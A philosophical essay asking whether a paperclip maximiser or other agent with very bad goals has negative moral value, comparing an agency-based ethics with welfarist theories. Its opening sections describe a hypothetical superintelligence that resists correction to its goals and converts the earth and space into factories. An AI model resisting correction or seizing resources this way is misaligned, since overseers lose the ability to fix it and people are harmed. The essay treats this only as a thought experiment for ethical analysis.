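# Whether an agent with very bad goals can have negative moral value

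## What does it mean to say that an agent has negative moral value?

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary, superhumanly intelligent artificial agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on artificial intelligence use the example to show how a machine could be extremely dangerous without being cruel. It also raises the question of whether the existence of an agent with such goals is bad in itself, apart from any damage the agent may do. Some writers think it is. The pseudonymous essayist Pumo, for example, ranks the maximiser below a rock in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*. Others think that only an agent's welfare and effects count, so its goals can make it dangerous but never bad in itself. The disagreement is hard to judge because "negative moral value" can express several claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

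The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, which determines what the agent ultimately wants and how it ranks outcomes. The resulting agent cares only about paperclips, so it converts first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It also resists correction, because it judges every option by its current goal, and giving up that goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom left open whether such a mind would be conscious.

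The paperclip maximiser destroys people without hating them. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* includes the slogan that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you"; your atoms are simply useful to it. The maximiser also isn't making a mistake. A companion entry, *Orthogonality Thesis*, explains why by distinguishing two ways of ranking outcomes. People rank them by how good they are, and the maximiser ranks them by how many paperclips they contain. When it dismantles a person for raw material, it acts on the correct factual judgment that this leads to more paperclips, not on a belief that human life is worthless. So nobody could talk it out of the plan by exposing a false belief about value.

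The example rests on a general claim about minds that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for very complex goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is less than some philosophers mean by "rationality". Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, though he cares about it on every other day, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Bostrom argued similarly that even if there are objective moral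 facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it has limited consequences for ethics. It implies that we can't conclude an agent's goals are good from the fact that it is very intelligent. Showing that the goals are bad, or that having them makes the agent bad, requires a theory of value, and there are also doubts about whether any neutral standard exists by which goals could be bad.

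### Value, welfare and status

Moral value is how good or bad something makes the world. For example, the end of a famine has positive moral value. Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, so a painful illness lowers the patient's welfare whoever the patient is. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) shows the difference. John's health is good for John. If John is a villain, you might deny that his health is a good thing, and even insist that it is a bad thing, while granting that it is good for him. The example shows that this view makes sense, which the debate about bad agents depends on, but it does not prove that a villain's health is bad.

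G. E. Moore, the philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern discussion, would not accept even that much. He thought "good for John" could only mean something simply good that is located in John's life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains. On that view, if the villain's health is good for him, it is also simply good.

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. Suppose someone is asked why it is good to help people in need, and eventually answers that it just is good for people to be pleased. That person has ascribed final value to people's pleasure. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of its effects, including what it prevents. An aspirin that stops a headache has instrumental value even if it does nothing else. Disvalue is the negative counterpart of either. Many philosophers use "intrinsic value"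 to mean final value. Christine Korsgaard objected that the two can differ, since a thing might be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

Chalmers says in *Sentience and Moral Status* that a being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view, humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. A being with moral status is a moral patient, and we owe it consideration. For example, Carlsmith observes in *The stakes of AI moral status* that you shouldn't kick a stray dog. Not every patient is a moral agent, which is a being that can tell right from wrong and act on reasons. The EA Forum's *Moral patienthood* gives the usual example of a baby, who is a patient but not yet an agent.

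Moral status and moral value are easily confused, and the question about bad agents can't be answered unless they are kept apart. A murderer's moral status concerns how others must treat him, while his moral value concerns whether the world is better for having him in it. Immanuel Kant credited all rational beings with an "absolute value", including those who lack a good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if he had meant moral value in this sense, any world with rational beings in it would seem to be the best possible, and Kant denied that ours is. The more sensible reading is that he was talking about how we ought to behave towards rational beings. An agent could therefore, at least in principle, have both full moral status and negative moral value.

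Philosophers disagree about which of these terms apply to the paperclip maximiser. It certainly has agency, since it can represent the world, choose among options and steer events accordingly. It is less clear whether an agent that feels nothing can have welfare. Delon argues in *Agential value* that all agents have welfare and moral status, whether or not they are sentient. Chalmers leans tentatively towards the view that a being must be conscious to have moral status, but he rejects the further requirement that it be able to feel pleasure or pain.

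"Misaligned" needs the most care, because AI researchers often use it in a different sense from the one that matters here. In the moral sense, an agent is misaligned if its goals point away from what is good. An example is an AI that wants as many smiles as possible and would rebuild human faces to get them. AI researchers often mean only that a system does not want what its makers wanted. A machine that faithfully carries out a poisoner's wishes is aligned in the researchers' sense but badly misaligned in the moral sense. Much of the literature on the paperclip maximiser is about misalignment in the researchers' sense. Many readers take the story to be about makers who specify the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was the first to mention the maximiser according to the Alignment Forum entry, says he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled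 on an arbitrary one. The difference hardly matters for the agent's moral value, since it ends up with the same goal either way.

A goal can also be strange without being misaligned. In the discussion under *On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)*, Pumo contrasts the maximiser with aliens whose goals are hard for us to understand but no more tied to destroying everything else than ours are.

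### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that an agent has negative moral value may be making any of these claims:

- Its effects are bad. The agent has instrumental disvalue, as a leaking dam does.
- Its life is bad for it. The agent has negative welfare.
- Its existence is bad in itself. An agent with such goals makes the world worse just by being there, whatever it brings about and however its life goes for it.
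- Its satisfactions count against the world and not for it. When it enjoys itself or gets what it wants, things are worse than if it had not.

Small variations on one case show that they are independent. In the original case, a mind in a sealed station on a moon watches a distant town through a telescope and wants the townspeople to suffer.

Suppose first that the agent feels nothing but has a transmitter, which it uses to poison the town's water. Someone who thinks only felt welfare has final value will say that the agent's effects are terrible but that nothing else about it is bad. On this view, the agent has no experiences that could be bad, its wish is just a fact about how it works, and its success adds nothing to the harm the townspeople suffer.

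Now suppose the mind has feelings but no transmitter, and watching the town thrive makes it miserable. On the same person's view, the mind's life is bad for it, and the world is worse by the amount of its misery. But the mind harms nobody, it has no satisfactions to count as good or bad, and its malice adds no further badness.

If the watcher again has no feelings and the town still thrives, the watcher affects nothing, feels nothing and gets nothing it wants. Someone who thinks that malice is bad in itself will still say that the world would be better without this mind, and the claim about its existence is then the only one that still applies.

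In the last variation, the watcher has its feelings back and an earthquake strikes the town. The watcher did not cause the earthquake but is delighted by it, and its life is going well. A person might think that the watcher's wish was harmless while it was idle, but that its delight makes a bad situation worse. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, uses a similar example, a torturer who takes pleasure in his victim's pain. Hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, implies that the torturer's pleasure improves the situation. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a motive for accepting the fourth claim.

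The different versions of the claim that an agent has negative moral value rely on different moral assumptions, because facts alone can't settle whether malice or malicious pleasure is bad. The facts show only that one version can be true when another is false. The versions also have different practical implications. If the problem is the agent's effects, confining it securely enough solves it. If the problem is that the agent's life is wretched, making it happy would solve it, but someone who thinks its satisfactions make the world worse would not want that. If the agent's existence is bad in itself, neither confinement nor happiness is enough, and the only remedies are changing its goals or ending its existence.

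### Two tests that can disagree

Moore proposed the isolation test as a way to find out what has final value. We imagine the thing existing "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe, and ask whether its existence would be good. The test excludes all of an agent's effects on others, so it is a natural way to examine the claim that the agent's existence is bad in itself.

The with-and-without comparison measures an agent's contribution as the difference in value between the world that contains the agent and the same world without it. That difference includes the agent's effects, even lucky ones. If a paperclip maximiser deflects an asteroid to protect its factories and happens to save humanity, its contribution may be positive, but the result of the isolation test does not change.

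The two can disagree most obviously because of the agent's effects, but they can also disagree when the agent has no effects at all. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. If one thing has value *a* on its own and another has value *b*, together they may be worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is the positive or negative value that comes from the relation between them.

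The principle applies directly to agents. Let *a* be the agent's value in isolation and *b* the value of the rest of the world without it. If the agent's arrival changes the rest of the world from *b* to *b′*, the with-and-without comparison gives

*a* + (*b′* − *b*) + *c*,

while the isolation test gives *a* alone. Return to the watcher and the earthquake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its pleasure would be worth 3 if it were alone in the universe and only imagined the victims. Suppose also that a real disaster together with someone's delight in it has an extra value of −5. The watcher did not cause the disaster, so *b′* equals *b*. The isolation test gives 3 and the comparison gives −2.

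Whether the watcher has negative value depends on where one puts the −5. Moore insisted that a part keeps the same value in every whole, so for him the watcher would still be worth 3 and the −5 would belong to the combination. Other philosophers let a part's value change with its surroundings, and they could say that the watcher itself is now worth −2. Hurka thinks a closely related choice, whether "intrinsic" goodness may depend on relations, has no substantive implications, since whatever one can say with one definition one can also say with the other. He is right about the total value, but whether "this agent has negative value" is true depends on which way of speaking one adopts, so two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about that sentence.

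The isolation test also has a weakness. If Korsgaard and Kagan are right that final value can depend on relations, then taking an agent out of its world may remove what made it good or bad for its own sake. Lincoln's pen, for example, would be an ordinary pen in a universe without Lincoln. The comparison's weakness is that somebody has to decide what "the same world" would have contained in the agent's place.

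### Four standing examples

Theories of value disagree about bad agents partly because their defenders have different agents in mind. Four examples keep the relevant features separate.

Bostrom leaves open whether the paperclip maximiser is conscious. The unfeeling maximiser is a version that has no consciousness and wants only as many paperclips as possible. It resembles what philosophers call a zombie, a being that functions much as a conscious one does but has no conscious experience. Chalmers thinks it is at least arguable that a zombie could have intelligence, rationality and agency.

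The contented maximiser has the same goal and enjoys its existence, so any difference in how we judge the two must come from the enjoyment.

The malicious agent wants others to suffer as an end in itself. The maximiser is indifferent to suffering, and would cause any amount of it or none, depending on what produces the most paperclips. The two may be similarly dangerous in practice. The Alignment Forum entry rates a powerful AI that nobody has specifically made benevolent as almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. If only effects matter morally, there is little reason to distinguish the two agents. If an agent's aims matter, they may differ sharply, because the malicious agent aims at harm, while the maximiser causes it only as a by-product.

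A powerless agent is any of these agents when it cannot affect anything outside itself. This case sets aside the agent's effects but keeps a world around it that it can still have hopes about. Most agents are powerless over something. A commenter in the online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* observed that a maximiser that had turned the whole accessible universe into paperclips might still want to convert other parts of the multiverse. The commenter suggested that if unsatisfied desires have negative value, even an agent this successful might be worse than nothing.

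## How does an ethics of agency conclude that a paperclip maximiser is worse than a rock?

Pumo ranks the paperclip maximiser below a rock in the second part of a two-part essay, *A Rationale for the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings*. Chase Carter edited and introduced the essay, which appeared on the EA Forum during a debate week on AI welfare. In the first part, which has the same title, Pumo argues that agents matter morally even if they feel nothing. In the second part, Pumo treats increasing agency as the goal of morality. The maximiser does badly by that standard because it would leave nobody else with any agency.

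The paper describes its second part as "extremely speculative". It says the text does not yet justify its confident tone, and suggests reading it as a what-if about how an objective theory of value might look in a world with many kinds of non-human minds. The second part is still worth examining closely because it tries to derive an agent's negative value from a general theory of what is good, whereas most people who find the maximiser repellent simply report that reaction.

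### The argument in steps

One commenter on the first part asked for a set of premises that lead logically to a conclusion. In that form, the argument of the whole essay runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is a system that keeps track of possible futures and selects among them. A system can do this without feeling anything.
2. What makes someone a moral patient is the part that chooses, not the part that experiences. So all agents matter, whether or not they feel.
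3. What is good for agents is to have more options, because more options help with almost anything an agent could want.
4. Agents are parts of one continuous system, so morality should increase the options open to all of them together.
5. These shared options grow non-linearly as agents connect and cooperate. They shrink when agents cut each other off, enslave each other or fight.
6. A goal system reduces the shared options to the degree that it is misaligned with them, and the goal of maximising one arbitrary thing at any cost is extremely misaligned.
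7. So a goal system of that kind has negative moral value.
8. The more capable an agent is, the more damage such a goal does through it. So a capable agent under the control of such a goal is worse than a rock, which is merely inert.

Pumo supports the first premise with two marbles that roll along the same path. Gravity and friction alone determine the first marble's path, while the second has an internal engine that selects its path by an algorithm. Both are deterministic, but Pumo says that only the second chose its path. Another example is a rock that chases you, anticipates your dodges and gets steadily closer to killing you. Even if an instrument showed that the rock felt nothing, you would hardly insist that it didn't really want to kill you.

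To support the second premise, Pumo asks what would be left of you if you lost one half of your mind. If you lost your feelings but kept everything that drives your choices, you would carry on with your projects and presumably want the feelings back. If only the feelings remained, the result would be an empty observer who might have some value but would not be you. Pumo concludes that the moral patient is the agent, and that feeling is something an agent can have and use. The example makes it plausible that you would survive as the half that chooses. But that is a point about identity, and someone could accept it while thinking that survival without any feeling would be worth nothing.

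The fourth and fifth premises set the essay apart from ordinary defences of freedom. They rest on a picture Pumo calls open dividualism, which treats individual agents as local concentrations of agency in a system without sharp boundaries, much as a human body consists of cells that each do a little steering of their own. Pumo thinks the agency of separate parts does not simply add up. If it did, someone could take a human apart and keep every cell alive in its own box, with a simulated environment offering all the choices a cell can handle, and nothing would be lost. A million times as many boxes would then be far better than a person. Pumo thinks that adding boxes raises the total only towards a ceiling below the agency of a plant, so even infinitely many would never reach what a single human can do. Likewise, any number of people who each live alone in a separate universe would not amount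 to humanity.

Pumo offers no formula for counting options. The obvious method, counting combinations of states, fails because connecting agents doesn't raise the count. If two agents can each be in ten states, the pair can be in a hundred, whether or not they ever meet. Pumo needs to count what agents can bring about, and comes closer to this by measuring choices partly by their "depth", meaning how far their effects can spread through the world. This is reasonable, but "non-linear" still only describes how the total should behave, and the essay gives no way to calculate it.

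Pumo considers an objection the maximiser could make, that turning everyone into paperclips is *its* choice. Pumo replies that this choice is inconsistent with treating agency as the primary value, however much the maximiser wants it and however much more of an agent it is than its victims. A comparison with slavery helps explain this. Some paperclips are worth having because they are useful, but the best number of slaves is zero. Free agents, tools, or some combination of them can do anything a slave can, and the point of slavery is to avoid having to negotiate. Pumo therefore says that the purpose of slavery, and not just its usual results, conflicts with universal agency. The maximiser's goal likewise can't be fully achieved unless everyone else's options disappear, which seems to be what Pumo means by saying that an extremely misaligned goal has negative value "by its very teleological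 structure".

### Can agents matter without feeling?

Anyone who thinks that only felt experience matters will reject the second premise. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) gives a standard statement of that position, which is that an AI with no experiences that feel good or bad isn't sentient, so it has no welfare to consider and is not a moral patient. A commenter on the first part of Pumo's essay went further and denied that an unfeeling machine has goals at all, because algorithms exist only when conscious observers interpret physical events as computations. Pumo granted that somebody determined enough could interpret a shaken bag of popcorn as computing almost anything. But if a maximiser began to consume star systems, any intelligent alien could work out its goal, and nobody could do that with the popcorn. This is a good answer to the claim that unfeeling goals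 are unreal, but it gives no reason to care about those goals.

Another commenter accepted that unfeeling agents could have goals but questioned the role of sympathy in the argument. The commenter would probably want to help a mind that had lost its feelings and wanted them back, because the commenter values feelings too. That sympathy is for what the mind wants, so it does not extend to a mind that never cared about feelings and just wants paperclips, even though both are agents.

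Pumo answered that feeling by itself is interchangeable between people, so it is unlikely to be what makes each of them a moral patient. Respecting an agent also means taking its aims seriously as aims. If someone wants to make great art, you help them by helping with the art, and a machine that makes them believe they have made it would not count. Carter added that a stupid goal is stupid whether or not the agent can feel. Carter wouldn't spend resources on helping an unfeeling AI make a billion paperclips, or on helping a human with the same fixation.

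Carter also had an argument for people who already value the satisfaction of preferences. If you would respect a stranger's wishes even though you were sure that overriding them would make the stranger happier, you value something besides pleasant feeling. Carter then asked what the stranger's feelings about the matter contribute if they could be entirely neutral. One possible answer is Moore's principle of organic unities, on which satisfying a conscious being's preference could have value even if neither the satisfaction of an unfelt preference nor a neutral experience has any. Carter could still ask why the combination matters, but it is coherent to hold that it does.

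These replies don't refute the commenter's point about sympathy. The authors say they wouldn't help with stupid goals, so they accept that whether an agent should be helped depends partly on what it wants. The first part of the essay therefore can't settle how to value the maximiser, and the judgment depends almost entirely on the account of misalignment in the second part.

Several philosophers have defended the second premise with more care, including Shelly Kagan in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). According to Brouwer and van der Deijl's *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), Kagan defines agency as having preferences and desires and acting on them. He takes a desire to be roughly a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would have desires in this sense even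 if it felt nothing, and Kagan thinks that switching it off forever would wrong it. He says something similar about imaginary extraterrestrial robots that express deep concern for their offspring but feel nothing.

Brouwer and van der Deijl object that Kagan's definition is too broad. A thermostat represents the temperature and acts to change it, and moss grows away from the sun. If the definition is purely behavioural, it is hard to see why it would exclude them, and if Kagan adds that an agent must care about something, then caring seems to require experience. Kagan told them that he could require more complexity in how a system represents its surroundings and responds to them, which HAL would have and a thermostat would not. They doubted that anyone could draw such a line in a principled way. Pumo accepts the consequence that Kagan wants to avoid, since on Pumo's view agency is continuous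 and everything has a trace of it. But Pumo thinks a chess program is mostly a tool that extends the agency of whoever uses it, so beating it over and over is not a form of torture.

A different route to the same premise starts from doubts about consciousness. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, assumes that the mind is wholly material. He argues that, if so, the consciousness we seem to find in ourselves either doesn't exist or is quite unlike what it seems to be. Our confidence that pain is bad comes largely from attending to how pain feels. If that attention misleads us about what pain is, we should also trust it less about whether pain is bad. Kammerer suggests looking to desires instead, since we can define a desire by what it does. A creature's desire for something makes that thing matter to it. The argument has little force for anyone who rejects materialism, and Leonard Dung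 has defended the importance of sentience against it. Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

Kammerer also warns against replacing sentience with another property that sorts all creatures into those that matter and those that don't. Desires range from a bacterium's crude responses to a person's wish to go on caring about something, and he thinks these differences of degree matter morally. Pumo's continuous notion of agency fits this advice, but treating agency as the one primary value from which all the others follow fits it less well.

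Delon thinks that agency is enough for welfare. On this view, it is good for an agent, as far as it goes, when its aims advance or when it exercises its agency by planning or exploring, and bad for it when something thwarts its aims. Delon, Cook and colleagues apply the idea to insects and other arthropods, which can have their goals frustrated whether or not they are sentient.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked how likely it was that a computer system with no capacity for experience could have welfare, and listed desires and robust agency among the possible grounds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that such a system could be a person, which is a stronger status than being a moral patient. They start from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which a person is someone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form,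 revise and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling. An artist who lives entirely for the work and is indifferent to being happy still has a conception of the good. They don't think current AI systems have both capacities, but they think a future system without feelings could.

All this makes the second premise defensible, but none of it implies that the maximiser is worse than a rock. On Delon's account, each new paperclip is good for the maximiser, and on Kammerer's, paperclips matter to it. Kagan holds that greater psychological capacities give a being higher status, so a superintelligent maximiser's interests might count for more than ours. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would probably not count it as a person, since it would abide by fair terms only while doing so produced paperclips. But that wouldn't give it negative value, since rocks aren't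 persons either and their value isn't negative. These philosophers are asking what we owe to an agent, whereas Pumo is asking how much value the agent adds to the world. Pumo's essay obscures the difference by using "moral patiency" and "moral value" almost interchangeably.

### Why a more capable agent is worse

Pumo calls extremely misaligned goals "negative multipliers". Such a goal can't exist on its own. It needs a mind to carry it out, and that mind would otherwise have added to everyone's options. The more the mind can do, the more the goal subtracts. Pumo puts Hitler in the same class as the maximiser, so the idea applies to people as well as machines. (Pumo also locates the badness in one part of the mind and not in all of it.)

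To illustrate how a multiplier works, using invented numbers, suppose an agent's value is its power times its alignment. Alignment runs from −1, for a goal that conflicts completely with everyone's options, to 1, for a goal that fully supports them.

| Alignment | Power 1 | Power 10 | Power 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −10 | −100 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −5 | −50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
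| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

An agent's score is its alignment multiplied by its power, so power has no value of its own. A rock has no power and scores 0, so every agent with negative alignment ranks below it. A slight misalignment of −0.1 at power 100 is as bad as complete misalignment at power 10. Changing the worst goal into the best one adds 2 points at power 1 and 200 at power 100, which is one reason Pumo would prefer to remove the goal and keep the mind.

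The real theory would be more complicated. Pumo thinks that an agent's value depends on the rest of the system, as a chess piece's value depends on its position. A player may rightly sacrifice the queen to protect a pawn that is about to win the game. Each copy of an agent is also worth less when the agent is easy to copy, so a very intelligent agent with many duplicates might matter less in an emergency than a simpler, irreplaceable one.

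Immanuel Kant made a similar point about people in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he argued that seemingly good qualities such as self-control and calm reflection can make a bad person worse. A scoundrel's coolness, he wrote, makes him far more dangerous and also directly more abominable in our eyes. The multiplier explains the danger well, since a calm poisoner makes fewer mistakes and poisons more people. But a theory that counts only the options people lose cannot account for Kant's second claim, that we find the cool scoundrel worse even before we know the results.

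The maximiser also may not be a scoundrel. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent doesn't need consciousness to grasp moral concepts or respond to moral reasons, so an agent that feels nothing could in principle be a scoundrel. But the standard maximiser responds only to reasons that concern paperclips. In that respect, it is more like a storm than like Kant's scoundrel, even though it is very intelligent.

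### What remains when the agent has no power

The argument's weakest step is from "this goal reduces everyone's options" to "an agent with this goal is bad in itself". If everyone else has 100 options in total without the maximiser and 40 with it, the with-and-without comparison gives the maximiser a value of −60. A rock changes nothing, so its value is 0, and the maximiser is worse than a rock.

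Even this calculation depends on how we count the maximiser's own options, because the fourth premise covers all agents together. If the maximiser has 30 options of its own, the total falls from 100 to 70. If it has 90, the total rises to 130 and the maximiser has improved the world. Pumo would reject the second result, and might say that an agent certain to choose paperclips leaves few futures open, whatever it is capable of doing. But then we are counting only the options an agent's goals would let it choose, and by that measure someone with firm moral principles has fewer options than someone who can't decide whether to steal.

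Even if we settle the count in Pumo's favour, so that the total falls by 60, others bear the whole loss. A flood that closed off the same 60 options would be just as bad, and nobody would call the flood bad in itself. So far the maximiser has only instrumental disvalue, and someone who cares only about felt welfare could also call it instrumentally bad because it kills people.

If the maximiser is sealed in a place from which it can never affect anything, everyone else has 100 options with or without it, so the loss is zero. The formula also gives zero if power means the ability to affect the world, because it multiplies by the maximiser's power, which is zero. Pumo's premises even suggest that the sealed maximiser is slightly better than a rock. Pumo holds that two agents who can never affect each other still make for more agency than one, other things being equal. The sealed maximiser can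 at least choose what to think about, so it might bring the total to 101.

Pumo could say that the sealed agent still has the potential to do harm, since the essay ties a thing's value to its potential as well as to what it is doing now. This is a sensible attitude to a real prisoner, who may escape. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly distinguish citizens who are committed to fair terms from those who would abandon them as soon as the balance of power shifted. The difference is important even if the two groups behave identically for years, but only because a society can't rely on the second group. That is a concern about effects, and a perfect seal would remove it.

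Another defence draws on Korsgaard's point that a thing's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, can depend on its relations to other things. Delon (2014) applies this point to vulnerability in *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*. He thinks vulnerability can be a basis of both final value and moral status. By the same reasoning, a powerful maximiser might be bad for its own sake because it threatens everyone else. Its disvalue would then be more than instrumental, which would fill part of the gap in the argument. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a sealed maximiser, because it threatens nobody.

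Pumo's comparison of bad goals to addictions is more helpful. An addiction reduces a person's options from within, even if it never affects anybody else. Suppose that the sealed mind could have had 10 options of its own, including mathematics and music, but its obsession with paperclips leaves it with 1. The goal has then removed 9 options, so in a clear sense it is bad even here. But the agent still contributes 1 and the rock contributes 0, so the example shows only that the sealed agent is worse than it might have been, not that it is worse than the rock.

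The remaining phrase, about teleological structure, does distinguish the two, because the sealed maximiser's goal still points towards a world in which nobody else has any options, and a rock has no such goal. But plans for a bomb that nobody will ever build also point towards destruction, and few people would think they make the world worse. Someone might answer that the maximiser wants something and the plans don't. That may be right, but it relies on a new premise, that wanting something bad is bad in itself even when it doesn't affect anyone's options. Pumo never argues for that premise, and it doesn't follow from the claim that options are good.

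## What do views that count only welfare say about such an agent?

Pumo's argument is missing the premise that wanting something bad is bad in itself, and welfarists reject that premise. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, defines welfarism as the view that well-being is the only intrinsic good. This implies the welfare-only principle, that an outcome's value depends only on how well or badly lives go in it. If everyone is as well off in one world as in another, the two worlds are equally good, even if the people are kind in one and cruel in the other. An agent's goals can matter only by affecting how its own life goes or what it does to others.

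To apply the principle, we need a theory of what makes a life go well and a rule for combining lives. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, stresses that these are separate, so knowing that everyone in a situation is doing well doesn't yet tell us that the situation is good. The simplest rule is to add up everyone's welfare. An agent's contribution is then

*w* + (*b′* − *b*),

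where *w* is the agent's own welfare, and *b* and *b′* now measure only other people's welfare. Moore's extra term *c*, for the value of combinations, has disappeared. The result can be negative only if the agent's life is bad for it or the agent makes others worse off.

J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, noted that utilitarians can disagree about whether to maximise total or average happiness. If we use the average, an agent can make the world worse just by being less happy than average. But a saint would lower the average as much as an equally happy sadist, so this effect doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

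### Three theories of welfare and four agents

Hedonism about welfare holds that only pleasure makes a life go better and only pain makes it go worse. The unfeeling maximiser has neither, so only its effects count, and when it is powerless it has the same value as a rock. The contented maximiser has positive welfare. Its delight in paperclips counts for as much as someone else's equally strong and lasting delight in their children. The malicious agent, if it has feelings, does well when it enjoys other people's suffering and badly when their happiness makes it miserable.

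Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. In the version Heathwood defends against objections, only basic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. On this view, dismantling a person does nothing for the maximiser's welfare until the paperclips appear, because it wants people's atoms only as raw material. But the malicious agent wants the suffering itself, so every victim's pain benefits it directly.

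It is less clear whether an unfeeling agent has the kind of desires that matter for welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing AI systems plausibly have well-being on desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories, even if they are not conscious. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading versions of these theories don't imply this, and Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that sentience should remain a requirement. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. The unfeeling maximiser clearly wants paperclips in the first sense. If welfare requires genuine attraction, and attraction requires feeling, then the maximiser does not benefit from getting paperclips, however many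 it gets.

An objective-list theory names several things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as knowledge and achievement. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know an enormous amount, and converting a galaxy into paperclips would be difficult. But some philosophers think that knowledge or achievement is good for someone only if its object is worthwhile. In *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, Law (2008) discusses Robert Adams's view that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent, and paperclips seem to have little excellence.

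A list of what is good for someone doesn't determine what is bad for them. Mathison argues that autonomy has no negative counterpart, so someone without it lacks a good but doesn't thereby suffer a bad. Achievement does have one, which Mathison calls anti-achievement. Derek Parfit's sample list in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) included sadistic pleasure among the things that might be bad for a person. If sadistic pleasure is bad for whoever feels it, the malicious agent's life could be bad for it even if it enjoys every minute.

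The table gives the agent's own welfare on each theory, leaving out its effects on others. A powerless agent has no such effects, so its own welfare is its whole value.

| Agent | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling maximiser | Zero | Zero if desires require feeling; otherwise positive or negative, depending on its success | Zero if the goods require consciousness; otherwise possibly positive |
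| Contented maximiser | Positive | Positive if it mostly gets what it wants | Positive if its pleasure, knowledge or achievements count |
| Malicious agent with feelings | Positive if it is happy, negative if it is miserable | Positive if others suffer, negative if they thrive and frustration counts below zero | Negative if sadistic pleasure is bad for it and outweighs the rest |
| Powerless agent | Depends only on how it feels | Often negative if frustration counts below zero | Probably low, since it can achieve little |

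None of these entries implies that a powerful maximiser is harmless. If the contented maximiser has a welfare of 10 and deprives everyone else of 1,000 units, its contribution is −990. But if its own welfare is 5,000, the same losses leave a contribution of 4,000, and the simple adding rule implies that the world is better with it. Smart considered a milder case, whether it would be better to replace most people with a larger population of contented sheep and pigs. He thought the question would never matter in practice because nobody would have any chance of getting such a plan adopted, but a contented maximiser would not need anybody's agreement.

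### Does a successful maximiser get what it wants?

A paperclip maximiser that has filled every galaxy it can reach may still want to fill the others. Whether its life is going well depends partly on how we describe its goal. If it wants to make as many paperclips as it can, it has succeeded completely. If its only desire is for all matter everywhere to be paperclips, it has failed. It is more natural to suppose that it wants each further batch as much as the last, in which case it has got some of what it wants but not all.

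Suppose there are 100 equal regions, and the maximiser has a desire of intensity 1 to fill each one. In Heathwood's statement of the theory, a satisfied basic desire is worth its intensity, a frustrated one is worth minus its intensity, and welfare is the sum. Mathison calls this treatment of unmet desires the frustration view. On the privation view, unmet desires add nothing. Peter Singer once suggested a third approach, in which creating an unsatisfied desire puts a debit in a "moral ledger" and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit.

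| How unmet desires count | 30 regions filled | 60 regions filled | All 100 filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privation view: no effect | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Frustration view: below zero | −40 | 20 | 100 |
| Singer's ledger: only debits count | −70 | −40 | 0 |

On the privation view, the maximiser's welfare can't be negative. On the frustration view, its welfare is negative whenever it has filled less than half of what it wants to fill. More generally, if it wants *N* regions filled and has filled *F*, and an unmet desire subtracts *k* times what the same desire would add if satisfied, its welfare is

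*F* − *k*(*N* − *F*).

*k* is 0 on the privation view and 1 on the frustration view. If *k* is above 0 and there are infinitely many regions that the maximiser wants but can't reach, conquering a finite number of regions will never bring its welfare up to zero.

The agent's welfare also depends on timing, because Heathwood's version counts a desire as satisfied only while the agent both has the desire and has what it wants. If a maximiser fills the 100 regions at a steady rate, its welfare at each moment is negative for the first half of the process and positive for the second, so its lifetime total reaches zero just as it finishes. After that, the total rises by 100 for every unit of time that the agent still wants the regions filled.

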